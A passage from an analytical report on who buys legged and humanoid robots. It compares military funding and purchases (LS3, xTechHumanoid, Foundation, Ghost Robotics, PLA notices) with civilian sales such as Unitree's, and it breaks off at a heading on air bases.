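Demand fell when the wars wound down. The Army planned to get rid of nearly half its small robots, which had few parts in common. iRobot's defence business had revenue of $45.5 million in 2014, about a quarter of its government and industrial division's revenue in 2010. In 2016 iRobot agreed to sell the business for up to $45 million and concentrate on consumers (Wilkers, 2016, *Arlington Capital Partners Strikes Potential $45M Deal for iRobot Defense Segment*).

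PackBot and TALON support part of the argument. Armed forces were the first large buyers of small tracked robots, and they bought quickly because soldiers were dying at a job that a teleoperated machine could do. But the demand depended on roadside bombs, and no civilian market of similar size replaced it. So far, no similar emergency has created demand for legged robots.

### The robot mule

The US Marines' experience with LS3, Boston Dynamics' walking load carrier, is the main precedent against armed forces buying first. Troops on foot may carry more than 100 pounds (45 kg) of equipment, and DARPA wanted a robot that could carry 400 pounds (181 kg) of a squad's load. According to DARPA's *LS3*, the robot could follow close behind a leader, follow more loosely while choosing its own path, or walk to a GPS position by itself.

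Boston Dynamics received a $32 million contract for its LS3 robot in 2010 and another worth almost $10 million in 2013, partly for a quieter power supply. Marines took the robot on patrols during a large Pacific exercise in 2014. Kyle Olson, a spokesman for the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab, said they saw it as "a loud robot that's going to give away their position" (Seck, 2015, *Marine Corps Shelves Futuristic Robo-Mule Due to Noise Concerns*). They also had no good way to repair it in the field or fit it into an ordinary patrol.

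The lab spent the last of the money on Spot, an electric quadruped and forerunner of the robot now on sale. It was quiet but could carry only about 40 pounds (18 kg). Captain James Pineiro of the Warfighting Lab said Spot had "exceeded the metrics", according to Stars and Stripes' *Marines send robodogs to the pound*. Pineiro wanted to use it for reconnaissance, but told Seck that it wasn't autonomous enough because a Marine had to steer it constantly. The Marines put both robots into storage.

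LS3 does not meet the buying rule because it took no one out of danger. It was meant to save effort, and its noise put the squad at greater risk. Spot's history also weakens the claim that armed forces readily accept teleoperation. Bomb technicians accepted it because the robot went where they would otherwise have gone. A patrol gains less from a robot scout that one of its members has to operate.

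LS3 is evidence that armed forces don't always buy what they fund, but it is weaker evidence against today's robots. It was a prototype, and the Marines never had a finished product to turn down. Some quadrupeds can now carry about as much as LS3, and electric motors have removed the engine noise. Repairing the robots and fitting them into a patrol are still problems.

### Who paid for the cheap robot dog

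From 2010 to 2020 the US Army funded a research alliance that included the University of Pennsylvania, MIT, Boston Dynamics and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Army also worked on its own quadruped, LLAMA, which Cowan's *US Army advances robotics development* describes as part of the same alliance. The alliance's most influential work was on cheap legs. Martina reports that in 2016 Pennsylvania researchers, including Gavin Kenneally, removed heavy central gearboxes and put the motors in the legs, which made it easier for a robot to sense and respond to the ground. They built on DARPA-funded work at MIT. The MIT laboratory then combined these ideas in the Mini Cheetah, a small quadruped it presented in 2019.

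Kenneally later founded Ghost Robotics. Ben Katz, who designed the Mini Cheetah's motor units, published the details in a master's thesis but did not manufacture the units, because he thought there would be no market. Within six months, Katz found Chinese companies selling copies on AliExpress, an online shop.

Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, cited both MIT's work and Kenneally's Army-funded paper in a 2016 master's thesis, and suggested uses in "defense, security, family and education". Katz told Reuters that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series match the Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter".

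Kenneally, who says the Army project became Unitree's first robot to sell at any scale, now competes with the company. But Katz gives a similar account, as does Jaret Riddick, who oversaw the project for the Army, and Wang's citations are on record. Unitree says it developed its motors, gearboxes and controllers itself. Both accounts may be partly right. Joao Ramos, another former MIT researcher, says Unitree copied the Mini Cheetah's shape and structure but did the engineering needed to mass-produce it. Unitree broke no rules, because the researchers had published their findings openly. Chinese state emergency funding also rescued the company from possible collapse in 2017, according to the research firm Kharon.

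The military origins of a technology therefore say little about who will buy it.

| Robot | Military research money | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| PackBot and TALON | DARPA programme from 1998 | US forces bought thousands, then far fewer |
| LS3 | More than $42 million | The Marines put it in storage |
| Vision 60 | Army-funded work at Pennsylvania | Ghost Robotics shipped about 1,000, mostly to military and government customers |
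| Unitree's quadrupeds | None directly, but Unitree used the published research | Unitree sold more than 18,000 in 2025 |

Riddick told Martina that the project started an American quadruped industry, but that the industry lacked support for large-scale production and Unitree "just kind of consumed that space". The Army had paid for research but had not placed the large orders that might have let an American company build thousands of robots.

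Public statements of interest are weaker evidence of a market than research contracts. Baptista reported that in August 2026 the PLA's official newspaper called for researchers to move humanoid technology from laboratories to military training grounds, but this was not a purchase order for robots.

The US Army has itself tried to buy Chinese robots. In September 2023 it obtained a waiver from the rules that favour American goods to buy two Unitree Go2s, on the grounds that American makers did not offer enough robots of satisfactory quality. Reuters could not establish whether that purchase went ahead. The Wire China's *While Politicians Fret, Unitree Is Selling Robots Across America* found that the Army had set aside more than $60,000 for four Unitree robot dogs since 2023. In one waiver, the Army said it wanted the robot for the Army Research Laboratory, which had funded the original research.

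## Who buys these robots now

Entertainment companies, universities and centres that record training data buy most humanoids today, and universities and consumers buy most quadrupeds. Armed forces and police buy few of either, though they account for a larger share of spending on expensive American models. Nobody publishes a count of military and police purchases, so any estimate has to start from market research firms' figures on how customers use the robots and from what a few makers disclose about who their customers are.

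### Humanoids by use

Counterpoint Research (2026) estimated that makers shipped over 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Its breakdown has no category for defence or policing.

| Use, first half of 2026 | Share of shipments | Robots, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, performance, data production and research | above 60% | over 13,200 |
| Service and guidance | about 19% | 4,200 |
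| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |
| Everything else | at most about 3% | 660 |

Data production means recording robots as they perform tasks, often under a person's control, to train software. The last row is the remainder after the other four, and rounding could add a point or so to it. Its 660 humanoids include any that armies bought for their own use, and any in homes, hospitals and mines that Counterpoint did not put in another group.

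Police robots may be in a different row. Some Chinese humanoids direct traffic, and Counterpoint could reasonably count those under service and guidance. If one in ten service robots worked for the police, which is only a guess, they and all of the last row would add up to about 1,080 robots, or 5% of the total.

The market research firm IDC found much the same pattern a year earlier. Its *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) put shipments for 2025 at more than 18,000, with over 85% of the robots used for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Factories, warehouses and all other uses, including military ones, accounted for less than 15%.

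A third firm, Smart Analytics Global, seems to contradict both. It classed more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026 as industrial or commercial, up from about 50% a year before, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint's service, manufacturing and logistics groups add up to only 37%.

The two firms' figures probably differ because they define "commercial" differently. AgiBot, the largest maker, sells a small humanoid popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for shows. Those robots would count as commercial if sorted by customer, but as entertainment if sorted by task. This is a guess, because the published summaries do not explain how either firm sorts its robots. The two firms disagree about how many humanoids do ordinary work, but neither reports a military market.

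Counterpoint's and IDC's figures support each other, which makes them more credible than either would be alone. But both firms may depend on information from the same Chinese makers, which have no reason to volunteer that a customer is an army.

### Why the totals differ

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in 2025 range from about 13,000 to more than 18,000. The lowest comes from the research firm Omdia, as Ngo (2026) reported in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 in 2026, up 210%, which implies about 16,000 for 2025.

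Part of the gap may come from what each firm counts as a humanoid. Counterpoint's leading makers include Galbot, which sells a two-armed robot on wheels, while Unitree excludes such robots from its own total. Unit counts also don't reflect size or price, so a 94 cm humanoid that the Chinese start-up Noetix sells for $1,380 counts the same as a $300,000 Phantom.

Firms can also count a robot when it is built, shipped or sold. The prospectus for Unitree's (宇树科技) planned Shanghai share listing, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), shows that in 2025 the company built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and sold 5,215. Most of the difference between shipments and sales consists of robots that customers had received or were waiting for but had not yet formally accepted.

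Small makers probably explain more of the gap between Omdia's and IDC's totals. Omdia's figure for AgiBot is 5,168, and Unitree's prospectus gives 1,079 full-size humanoids for UBTECH. Adding Unitree's own shipments brings the sum to about 11,800. That leaves about 1,200 robots for all other makers in Omdia's total and more than 6,000 in IDC's. China alone had over 140 humanoid makers in 2025 (Chan, 2026, *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*), and most of them publish no accounts.

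The firms disagree even about the big manufacturers. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint credits Unitree with more than 7,000 humanoids, while Smart Analytics Global credits it with about 5,900. That gap of at least 1,100 robots is larger than the "everything else" row in Counterpoint's breakdown, so the 660 is a rough ceiling rather than a count. The error would have to be far larger for armed forces to be the main buyers.

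### Unitree's customers

Unitree is the largest maker of quadrupeds and one of the two largest makers of humanoids. Its accounts are firmer evidence than the market estimates because an auditor has checked its revenue.

| Unitree in 2025 | Sold | Average price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrupeds | 23,037 | 30,300 yuan (about $4,500) | 698 million yuan ($103 million) |
| Humanoids | 5,215 | 166,400 yuan (about $24,500) | 868 million yuan ($128 million) |

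Research and education brought in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Commercial consumption, such as demonstrations and displays, made up 17.4%, and industry 9%. These shares come from *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business* (Hernández Dalas, 2026), a blog post that summarises the company's answers to the stock exchange. A blog post is a weak source for exact percentages, but ChinaTalk describes the same filings in similar terms.

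Unitree has no category for the military or the police. Its industry group includes inspection of power grids, tunnels and gas pipelines, as well as emergency response, according to ChinaTalk. The prospectus does show one public safety customer, the Hangzhou fire and rescue service, which owed Unitree 2.5 million yuan (about $370,000) at the end of 2025. The debt equaled about 0.15% of the year's revenue and made the service Unitree's third-largest debtor. Unitree also owns part of a research institute for emergency robots.

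Unitree's five largest customers brought in only 12% of its revenue in 2025, and the largest, an unnamed European company or institution, brought in 3.1%. The second largest was JD.com, an online retailer that mainly resells Unitree's consumer robot dogs. Distributors accounted for another 38% of revenue. Unitree knows which distributors placed those orders, but it may not know who ended up with the robots.

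Unitree warns investors that short-term demand, such as robot rental, may cool and push prices down across the industry. If civilian shows and rentals shrink, armed forces and police will make up a larger share of the market even without buying more robots.

### Military laboratories and the research category

The research category could include some military customers. The US Army, for example, planned a purchase for its own research laboratory, and a seller would naturally record such a sale under research and education. The same goes for sales to a military university in China or to a civilian university spending a defence grant. If a distributor places the order, the sales record might not show the final customer.

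Armed forces are unlikely to be the dominant buyers of Unitree's humanoids. Research and education made up 73.6% of the company's humanoid revenue, so armed forces would have to account for more than two thirds of that category to make up half of the total. They would also have to place many small orders, since even the largest customers are small. If military laboratories accounted for a tenth of the category, they would bring in about 7% of humanoid revenue. That is possible, but no public data support it.

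Unitree withholds the names of three of its top five customers for 2025, all of them foreign, and of one leading Chinese customer in 2023 and 2024. Companies often keep customers' names private for ordinary commercial reasons, so this is weak evidence of military sales.

China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) says Unitree was founded as a civilian robotics company, but in May 2025 the US House of Representatives' committee on China called for the government to list it as a Chinese military company. Neither label shows how many robots the PLA has bought. Chinese military purchase notices are a better source for that than Unitree's sales categories.

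### Who buys quadrupeds

Unitree sold 33,294 quadrupeds from 2023 to 2025, and its Hangzhou rival Deep Robotics sold 4,195, some with wheels on their legs. Ghost Robotics has shipped about 1,000 in total. *Unitree Going Public*, by chinatechbite, puts Unitree's share of the world market at roughly 70% but gives no source. That is plausible as a share of units sold, because Unitree sells so many cheap robot dogs.

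About 80% of the quadrupeds Unitree sold in 2024 went to research, education and consumers, and the rest went to industrial work such as inspection and firefighting, according to *Unitree Technology plans IPO filing in Q4* (Chen, 2025). The company sold 7,136 that year, so if the 80% refers to units, about 1,400 went to industry. Most of those clearly did not go to soldiers or police, but even if all of them had, that would have been only about a fifth of the quadrupeds Unitree sold.

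The industrial buyers are large companies. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* lists State Grid, China Southern Power Grid, the oil companies PetroChina and Sinopec, and the steelmaker Baowu. They use quadrupeds in substations, chemical plants and underground coal mines, partly to keep workers out of danger. This weakens the argument that armed forces will buy first because they gain most from protecting people. A power company can also use a robot on the same inspection route every day.

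Deep Robotics lists security among its markets, alongside inspection, logistics, research and education. The company does not separate private guards from police, so some of its 4,195 robots may patrol for the state. Police and civilian buyers are hard to separate, partly because a robot dog may do the same job at a power station as at an air base.

### Expensive Western robots

Ghost Robotics is the clearest case of a maker that depends on defence, because its customers are mostly military and government. The South Korean defence company LIG Nex1 bought 60% of it in 2024. The deal valued Ghost Robotics at $400 million, according to Oitzman (2024), in *LIG Nex1 takes controlling shares of Ghost Robotics for $240M*. Ghost Robotics said the purpose of the deal was to develop robots for industrial as well as defence markets.

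Even this customer base is less secure than it looks. In December 2025 the US military still had no formal requirement for quadrupeds, Roaten reported in *Ghost Robotics unveils new robotic arm for UGV*. A requirement is an official statement that a service needs a certain type of equipment, and large, regular purchases usually depend on one. Ghost Robotics was expecting new funding, but it had made its American sales up to then without a requirement.

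Boston Dynamics' customer mix is harder to judge because, as a subsidiary of Hyundai, it has not had to publish a prospectus like Unitree's. Its product pages describe how customers, including police, can use Spot but don't give each group's share of sales. The available information on Spot therefore doesn't show whether defence and police are the largest buyers of expensive quadrupeds. ANYmal, the other well-known Western model, is aimed at industrial inspection.

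Civilians are ahead of armed forces and police in buying expensive humanoids. Atlas's first customers are civilian, and Agility Robotics, an American company, sells its Digit humanoid for warehouse and factory work. The Robot Report gives a price of about $200,000 for a Digit, plus $20,000 for installation and about $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, or a rental of about $8,500 a month. That is two thirds of what Foundation charges the US government for a Phantom.

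Agility plans to deploy around 800 of its next Digit model in 2027 and 7,000 by 2030. It made these projections for investors and may not meet them, but it expects to find enough customers in civilian logistics and industry. Only Foundation has built its business around military use.

### Revenue and research money

The military looks much more important in the quadruped market by revenue than by units sold. Ghost Robotics, an American company that sells mainly to governments, would have brought in about $165 million if all of its roughly 1,000 robots had sold for $165,000 each. Unitree, the world's largest maker, brought in about $154 million over three years from 33,294 quadrupeds.

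That comparison overstates Ghost Robotics' position relative to Unitree. A well-equipped Vision 60 sells for $165,000, but earlier robots probably sold for less. Ghost Robotics' 1,000 robots also cover its whole history, while Unitree earned two thirds of its $154 million in 2025 alone, so Unitree is likely to be well ahead in any single recent year. The calculation also leaves out Spot and ANYmal, whose civilian customers pay high prices too. Revenue supports the claim that governments are major customers for quadrupeds, but it is not enough to show that they are the main ones.

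Armed forces account for a small share of the humanoid market, even measured by revenue. Smart Analytics Global expects the industry to earn about $1.6 billion in 2026. To provide a tenth of that, armed forces would have to buy about 530 of Foundation's Phantom robots in a year at $300,000 each, and Foundation has not come close to making that many.

Military money is more prominent in research. Foundation's $24 million in Pentagon contracts is slightly more than the 145 million yuan (about $21 million) Unitree spent on research and development in 2025. The Pentagon's contracts for the LS3 robot mule totaled more than $42 million, while Unitree spent about $39 million on research from 2023 through 2025. These comparisons are rough because military contracts can run for several years and engineers cost less in China.

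Private investors can now outspend the Pentagon on these robots. Unitree planned to raise 4.2 billion yuan (about $610 million) from its share listing, about 25 times the value of Foundation's contracts, and to put nearly half of it into AI models for its robots. Contracts the size of Foundation's can still shape a small company, but they are unlikely to set the direction of the whole industry.

### China and the United States

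Buyers also differ by country. Smart Analytics Global estimates that Chinese customers accounted for more than 85% of world demand for humanoids in the first half of 2026, so world totals mostly reflect Chinese demand. The Chinese state is a major buyer, largely through its companies. Chinese humanoid orders came to more than 2 billion yuan (about $295 million) in 2025, and Morgan Stanley found that many came from state-owned enterprises, for power plants, data centres and entertainment, as Chan reported. Counting all state purchases as government demand would show a large public market, but most of it would be unrelated to the armed forces or police.

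Western makers ship far fewer humanoids than Chinese ones. Smart Analytics Global estimates that Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of humanoids in the first half of 2026, which would leave fewer than 600 for all other makers combined. An order for 100 Phantoms would have been at least a sixth of that total. Omdia's figures for 2025 are similarly low, with a few hundred robots or fewer each for Tesla and the American start-up Figure AI.

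With sales this small, the armed forces could become the leading buyers in the United States, though they are far from that worldwide. US restrictions on new foreign-made robots could make this more likely. American universities rely heavily on cheap Chinese models, and if they can't buy the next generation, civilian sales could fall while the Pentagon's budget stays the same, leaving the armed forces as the leading buyers in a smaller market.

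## How armed forces pay for them

Armed forces would have to place large orders to become the leading buyers of humanoids in the United States, but so far they have paid mostly for research, contests and small batches of robots. The Pentagon usually buys a new kind of equipment in steps, from a prize of a few thousand dollars to a programme worth hundreds of millions, and news reports tend to call every step a contract.

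### From a prize to a fleet

The cheapest step is a prize contest, which shows the Army what companies can do but doesn't supply it with equipment. The Army's xTech programme asks companies for short papers, invites the best to demonstrate their technology and gives the winners cash. The U.S. Army's *xTechSearch 9 advances finalists powering defense and commercial impact* describes one broad contest that gave each finalist $5,000. The Army planned to pay 24 winners another $25,000 each and let them propose a research contract.

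The research contract usually comes from Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a federal scheme with three phases. Phase I pays for a study of whether an idea can work, and Phase II pays for a prototype. Phase III has no SBIR money, so an agency that wants the product pays from its own budget. It can skip a new competition because the company has already competed in an earlier phase. The Army puts more than $350 million a year into small businesses through the scheme, according to its *Accelerating the Army's AI Strategy*.

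The Pentagon can also sign a prototype agreement, which has lighter rules than an ordinary purchase. If companies competed for the agreement and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can order production models without another competition. The last step is a programme of record, for which one of the armed services writes a formal requirement and gets a dedicated budget line covering the robots, spares, training and repairs.

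| Step | What the money buys | Typical sum for one company |
|---|---|---|
| Prize contest | A demonstration | $5,000 to $100,000 |
| SBIR Phase I | A feasibility study | Up to a few hundred thousand dollars |
| SBIR Phase II | A prototype | Up to about $2 million |
| SBIR Phase III | More development, or finished products | No limit, but no money set aside |
| Prototype agreement | Equipment for troops to test | Often millions of dollars |
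| Budgeted programme | A fleet, with spares and training | Often hundreds of millions |

Projects usually stop between the prototype and the budgeted programme. The Pentagon keeps research money separate from purchase money, and it starts writing each budget about two years before it can spend the money. A small company with a successful prototype therefore has to stay in business during the wait, and it needs a service that wants the robot enough to give up something else. The LS3 robot mule project stopped at this stage. The tracked robots used in Iraq and Afghanistan got past it because commanders bought them through an urgent process instead of waiting for a normal programme.

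The U.S. Army has tried to shorten the gap by giving soldiers prototypes sooner. In October 2025 it brought 40 teams with drones and other uncrewed machines to a contest in Texas and chose 20 of them. Each received $20,000 and the chance to compete for up to $2 million in prototype funding, according to the Bush Combat Development Complex, which hosted the event. The chosen teams are to work with Army units from January 2026 to July 2027, according to the Army's *xTechOverwatch competition showcases autonomous capabilities*. This is a harder test than a demonstration, but it does not guarantee an order.

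### The Army's humanoid contest

The Army's xTechHumanoid competition offered up to $490,000 in prizes and up to $1.25 million for follow-on contracts (Hepburn, 2025, *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*). Up to ten finalists would get $25,000 each. Up to two makers of whole robots would then win $75,000 each, and up to three makers of parts or software would win $30,000 each.

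The prizes and the follow-on pool together come to $1.74 million, less than the government would pay Foundation for six Phantom humanoids. Since 2018 xTech has given out more than $30 million in 45 competitions, or about $670,000 each, so the prizes for humanoids were a little below average.

The Army was looking for robots that could eventually work beside soldiers. Baptista reported that the roles included reconnaissance, clearing obstacles, handling hazardous materials and fighting in cities. The Army received 103 proposals and chose ten finalists, nine of which demonstrated their technology at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, on 9 and 10 September 2026, according to Yam News's *美國陸軍機器人競賽評選贏家 推進人形科技軍事探索* (2026). It named five winners on 29 September, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*. InternetUA's *Військові США обрали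 найкращих бойових роботів-гуманоїдів* (2026) lists what each winner demonstrated.

| Winner | What it demonstrated |
|---|---|
| Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) | Alex, a complete humanoid |
| ACEs Group | A power system with energy storage, designed for humanoids |
| Hydroplane | Light, compact generators for places that are hard to supply |
| RAS Labs | Fingertip sensors that detect pressure, shape and slipping |
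| Velocity Explorations | Software that turns a commander's intent into actions for a robot |

Alex is about 1.79 m tall and weighs 85 kg. IHMC designed it to move at 1.5 m/s or more, run for at least two hours on its battery and continuously handle loads of 15 kg or more, according to ETNews's *장병 대신 위험 임무…美 육군 '로봇 병사' 시험* (2026). Fifteen kilograms is about a third of what a Marine on foot may carry. The robot has 29 joints and protection against bullets or fragments, and it combines AI with human control, according to TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026).

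The Army could have chosen two complete robots but chose one. Its rules planned for three makers of parts and software, but it chose four, two of which supply power. The military group that ran the contest with xTech plans to use the results to work on power and energy limits, which it thinks could hold back humanoids and other robots in the field. The Army seems to see the humanoid more as a set of unsolved engineering problems than as a product it could order.

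The contest is weaker evidence about the whole industry. Its top prize was about equal to the launch price of one Spot, which gave large manufacturers little reason to enter. The rules also excluded companies already under government contract for related work, which may have kept out Foundation. Alleyne (2025), in *This New Startup Plans to Deploy 50,000 Humanoid Robots by 2027*, notes that Tesla, Apptronik and 1X have concentrated on industrial and commercial customers. The best American humanoids may therefore not have been at Quantico. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, called xTech "our method of surveying the industry landscape", but it covers only companies that choose to enter.

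IHMC, the only winner with a whole robot, also has no simple route to an order because it is a non-profit research institute, not a manufacturer. The contest's final award includes the offer of an SBIR contract, according to AviationPros' *U.S. Army xTech Humanoid Competition Announces Hydroplane as Finalist* (2026). Only for-profit companies can hold one, so IHMC would have to work through a company or get a different kind of contract. Someone would still have to build a factory.

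### Foundation's $24 million

Foundation bought Boardwalk Robotics, which had worked closely with IHMC, a few months after Foundation started in 2024, according to WIRED. Foundation's research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force have a combined value of $24 million and include an SBIR Phase III award, which The Independent (Uganda) (2026) describes as effectively making it an approved military vendor. That description is generous, because a Phase III award lets an agency buy from a company without a new competition but doesn't oblige anyone to buy.

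Reports have also made the $24 million sound newer than it is. In April 2026, Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* described a single contract that Foundation had "recently secured". Six weeks earlier, Ukrainska Pravda's *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* (2026) had reported, citing Time magazine, that the company already held several contracts with the same total. WIRED called the claim of a $24 million contract "a bit fuzzy".

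Foundation acquired some of its contracts by buying Boardwalk. The Next Web reports that these included an Air Force SBIR award worth about $1.8 million, while Wilkins writes that the whole $24 million reportedly resulted from the purchase. If Wilkins is right, the Pentagon first chose a small robotics firm with links to a respected institute, and Foundation got its Pentagon contracts by buying that firm.

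The contracts pay for tests, including tests of robots breaching enemy positions. The tests with American troops had not yet begun when these reports appeared. Foundation was due to begin trials with a Marine Corps course that teaches forced entry into buildings. eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions* reported that the company hoped to start testing with the US military within 12 to 18 months. According to Wilkins, it has also talked to the Department of Homeland Security about patrolling the Mexican border, though these talks may not lead to an order.

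### Targets and finished robots

Foundation's production plans are on a very different scale from its contracts. Alleyne reported in December 2025 that the company aimed to build about 40 robots that year, 10,000 in 2026 and another 40,000 in 2027. The 2026 target would be a 250-fold increase in one year. The Next Web put the company's total funding at roughly $21 million.

The target for 2026 is out of reach. *特朗普之子入局机器人赛道，联手AMD造人形机器人* (刘, 2026) reports that Foundation said in July it would open a factory in October able to make 5,000 robots a year. Even if that factory had opened on time and run at full capacity from the start, it could have made only 1,250 by the end of December. Smart Analytics Global's estimates imply that all non-Chinese makers combined accounted for fewer than 600 humanoids in the first half of the year. Such counts may omit some of the robots Foundation leases, but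 nothing suggests they omit thousands.

It is unclear how many Phantoms exist. Two went to Ukraine for testing. The company also says that its robots helped to make more than 24,000 cars in 2025, and that they work on a car assembly line around the clock, five days a week. If it kept those hours for a year, a single robot could reach that total by handling about four cars an hour.

Another reason to be cautious about the company's own figures is an incident recounted by The Next Web. In 2024, CNBC reported that Foundation had told potential investors that General Motors had committed to invest and had placed a $300 million order. General Motors denied this. Mike LeBlanc, a co-founder and former Marine, confirmed the denial and said he was "embarrassed" that the marketing material existed.

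Foundation's immediate problem is cash. It missed its payroll on 30 October 2026 and had not paid its staff by 14 November, according to Economy Media's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup Foundation Misses Payroll, CNBC Says* (2026), which summarises CNBC's reporting. In August staff waited about two days for their pay, until an investor lent the company money. CNBC also reported that the chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, borrowed $4.6 million from the company in 2024, which people familiar with the matter said went towards a house. By early December the company was in crisis and had dismissed a co-founder, according to Violante's *Foundation Future Industries, stipendi saltati e CEO sotto accusa* (2026).

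A firm with $24 million in government contracts can run out of money because such contracts normally pay for specified work as the company does it, often over years, and not for building a factory. The announced value may also be the most the government could spend, which can be well above what it has committed. Pathak told Semafor that the company planned to "validate this year and scale next year", but scaling requires an investor or a large order, and the company was struggling to close its latest funding round.

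### The president's son

Eric Trump, a son of President Donald Trump, invested in Foundation, became its chief strategy adviser and promoted its Pentagon contracts on television. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the contracts "corruption in plain sight". A Foundation spokesperson told CNBC, according to eWeek, that Eric Trump had invested before taking the advisory role and shared the company's wish to strengthen American manufacturing. The White House denied any conflict of interest, according to *War of Aggression on Iran* (2026), a news report republished by TRANSCEND Media Service.

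Boardwalk joined Foundation in 2024, and Eric Trump has been an investor since early 2026, according to 刘. If Foundation's contracts came mostly with Boardwalk, his role can't explain why the Pentagon first awarded them. The Pentagon's future decisions are the stronger worry. Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint is partly about missing safeguards. In March 2026 her office's *Following New Pentagon Response, Warren and Blumenthal Press Hegseth* (2026) published a Pentagon reply to the two senators that, in their view, showed no protection against conflicts of interest over the Trump family's investments in defence companies. Foundation's statement explains why Eric Trump joined but doesn't address safeguards. Safeguards would matter much more if a service had to choose between Phantom and a rival for a budgeted programme.

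### Robot dogs without a programme

Ghost Robotics has got further with armed forces than any maker of humanoids, even though the US military had no formal requirement for quadrupeds as late as December 2025. The company sold its robots without such a requirement, which normally leads to the purchase of a fleet.

American military units pay for fuel, repairs and small equipment from an operating budget. Congress lets them use it for items below a set price, which it raised to $350,000 in the 2023 budget. A Vision 60 at $165,000 is well under that limit, so a base can buy two or three without a dedicated programme. A Phantom at $300,000 would also fit. Such purchases can add up, but they depend on individual commanders' enthusiasm, and each new commander can drop the idea.

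Robot makers can also sell to foreign armed forces. The quadrupeds meant for Japan's ground and air forces are stronger evidence of demand than a contest, because those forces had chosen a finished robot for specific jobs.

The largest single payment in this market was the $240 million that the South Korean defence company LIG Nex1 paid for 60% of Ghost Robotics. That was probably more than customers had paid for all the robots Ghost Robotics had ever shipped, and it valued the whole company at the price of about 2,400 of its Vision 60 robots. LIG Nex1 was evidently counting on later orders from South Korea, the United States or industry, and it can wait longer for them than a start-up could.

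### Chinese purchase notices

The PLA's interest is easier to document than its spending. Baptista's Reuters investigation reviewed more than 100 procurement notices, academic studies, patents and other records, and found that Chinese military institutions were seeking to buy humanoids and the technology to train them. The purchases it describes are few and small:

| Date | What the PLA or its researchers sought |
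|---|---|
| May 2025 | One humanoid, with installation and technical training |
| September 2025 | A system for humanoid perception and dexterous handling |
| June 2026 | A system to collect and label camera, radar and motion data, budgeted at about $300,000 |

The September notice gave a contact address at the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's leading research institution. These purchases are for laboratory use. An army that buys one humanoid with training included wants to learn how to use it, and a $300,000 budget for training data would buy one Phantom. Reuters could not determine whether the first two orders had been filled, and it found no evidence that an operational PLA unit had an armed humanoid.

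Quadrupeds appear in earlier notices. In November 2024 the PLA sought AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together for threats and clear explosives, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. Investment in Chinese military quadrupeds may be much larger than these notices suggest. The Next Web reports that WuBa Intelligent Tech secured about $69 million for its RoboWolf quadrupeds with backing from Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer. That is almost three times the value of Foundation's contracts.

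Public notices understate what the PLA buys, because armed forces keep some purchases secret and state arms makers can develop robots without a public tender. One of them, Norinco, has a full-size humanoid called Fuxi, which it describes as suitable for sentry duty and reconnaissance. The PLA has less need than the Pentagon to pay for development, because Chinese companies made about 95% of the humanoids shipped in 2025, according to a BofA Global Research estimate. It can wait for civilian demand to lower prices before buying.

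Chinese military researchers seem to expect that armed forces will have to wait for humanoids. Wang Yonghua, of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, wrote that humanoids would need technical breakthroughs, cheaper manufacturing and industrial-scale production before they became widespread military equipment. Researchers at the defence technology university based a study on equipment that might be available in five to ten years. A large fleet order in the next year or two would contradict both.

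### Drones and wheeled robots

Military spending on legged and humanoid robots is at an early stage compared with spending on other uncrewed systems. In 2023 the Pentagon began Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems, mostly drones, with about $1 billion over two years. In March 2026 the drone and defence software company Anduril won a ten-year Army contract for Lattice, its AI platform. The Next Web values the contract at $20 billion. Lattice isn't a robot, and the Army may not spend the full amount, but an average of $2 billion a year would be more than 80 times the total of Foundation's contracts.

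| Spending | Sum |
|---|---|
| PLA system for humanoid training data | About $300,000 |
| xTechHumanoid, prizes and follow-on pool | Up to $1.74 million |
| Foundation's research contracts | $24 million |
| US Army's small robots in Iraq and Afghanistan | More than $700 million |
| Replicator, over two years | About $1 billion |
| Anduril's contract, over ten years | $20 billion |

Wheeled and tracked robots also outnumber legged ones. ARX Robotics, a European maker of ground vehicles for supply and reconnaissance, is expanding to 1,800 vehicles a year at a new British plant, according to The Next Web. If it succeeds, the plant will build more robots in one year than Ghost Robotics has shipped in total.

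The U.S. Army also held a trial of uncrewed ground vehicles in Vilseck, Germany. 170 companies applied, 17 reached the finals and five won, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army awards XTech win to ABRIS DG unmanned support vehicle*. The Army tested one of the winners, UNEX, on jobs that included launching small drones by remote control and towing JLTVs, the Army's armoured patrol trucks. The trial lasted two weeks, while the humanoid contest at Quantico lasted two days. UNEX already had ordinary military work to do, whereas the Quantico contest was still a test of whether humanoids could do any.

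## What soldiers use them for

Guarding air bases is the best-established military job for legged robots. The routes are familiar, a charger is close by and the robots are not under fire. Soldiers have also sent robot dogs into tunnels and buildings closer to combat, but in small numbers and with few published results. Ground robots have become part of daily fighting only in Ukraine, and most of those run on wheels or tracks.

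### Air bases

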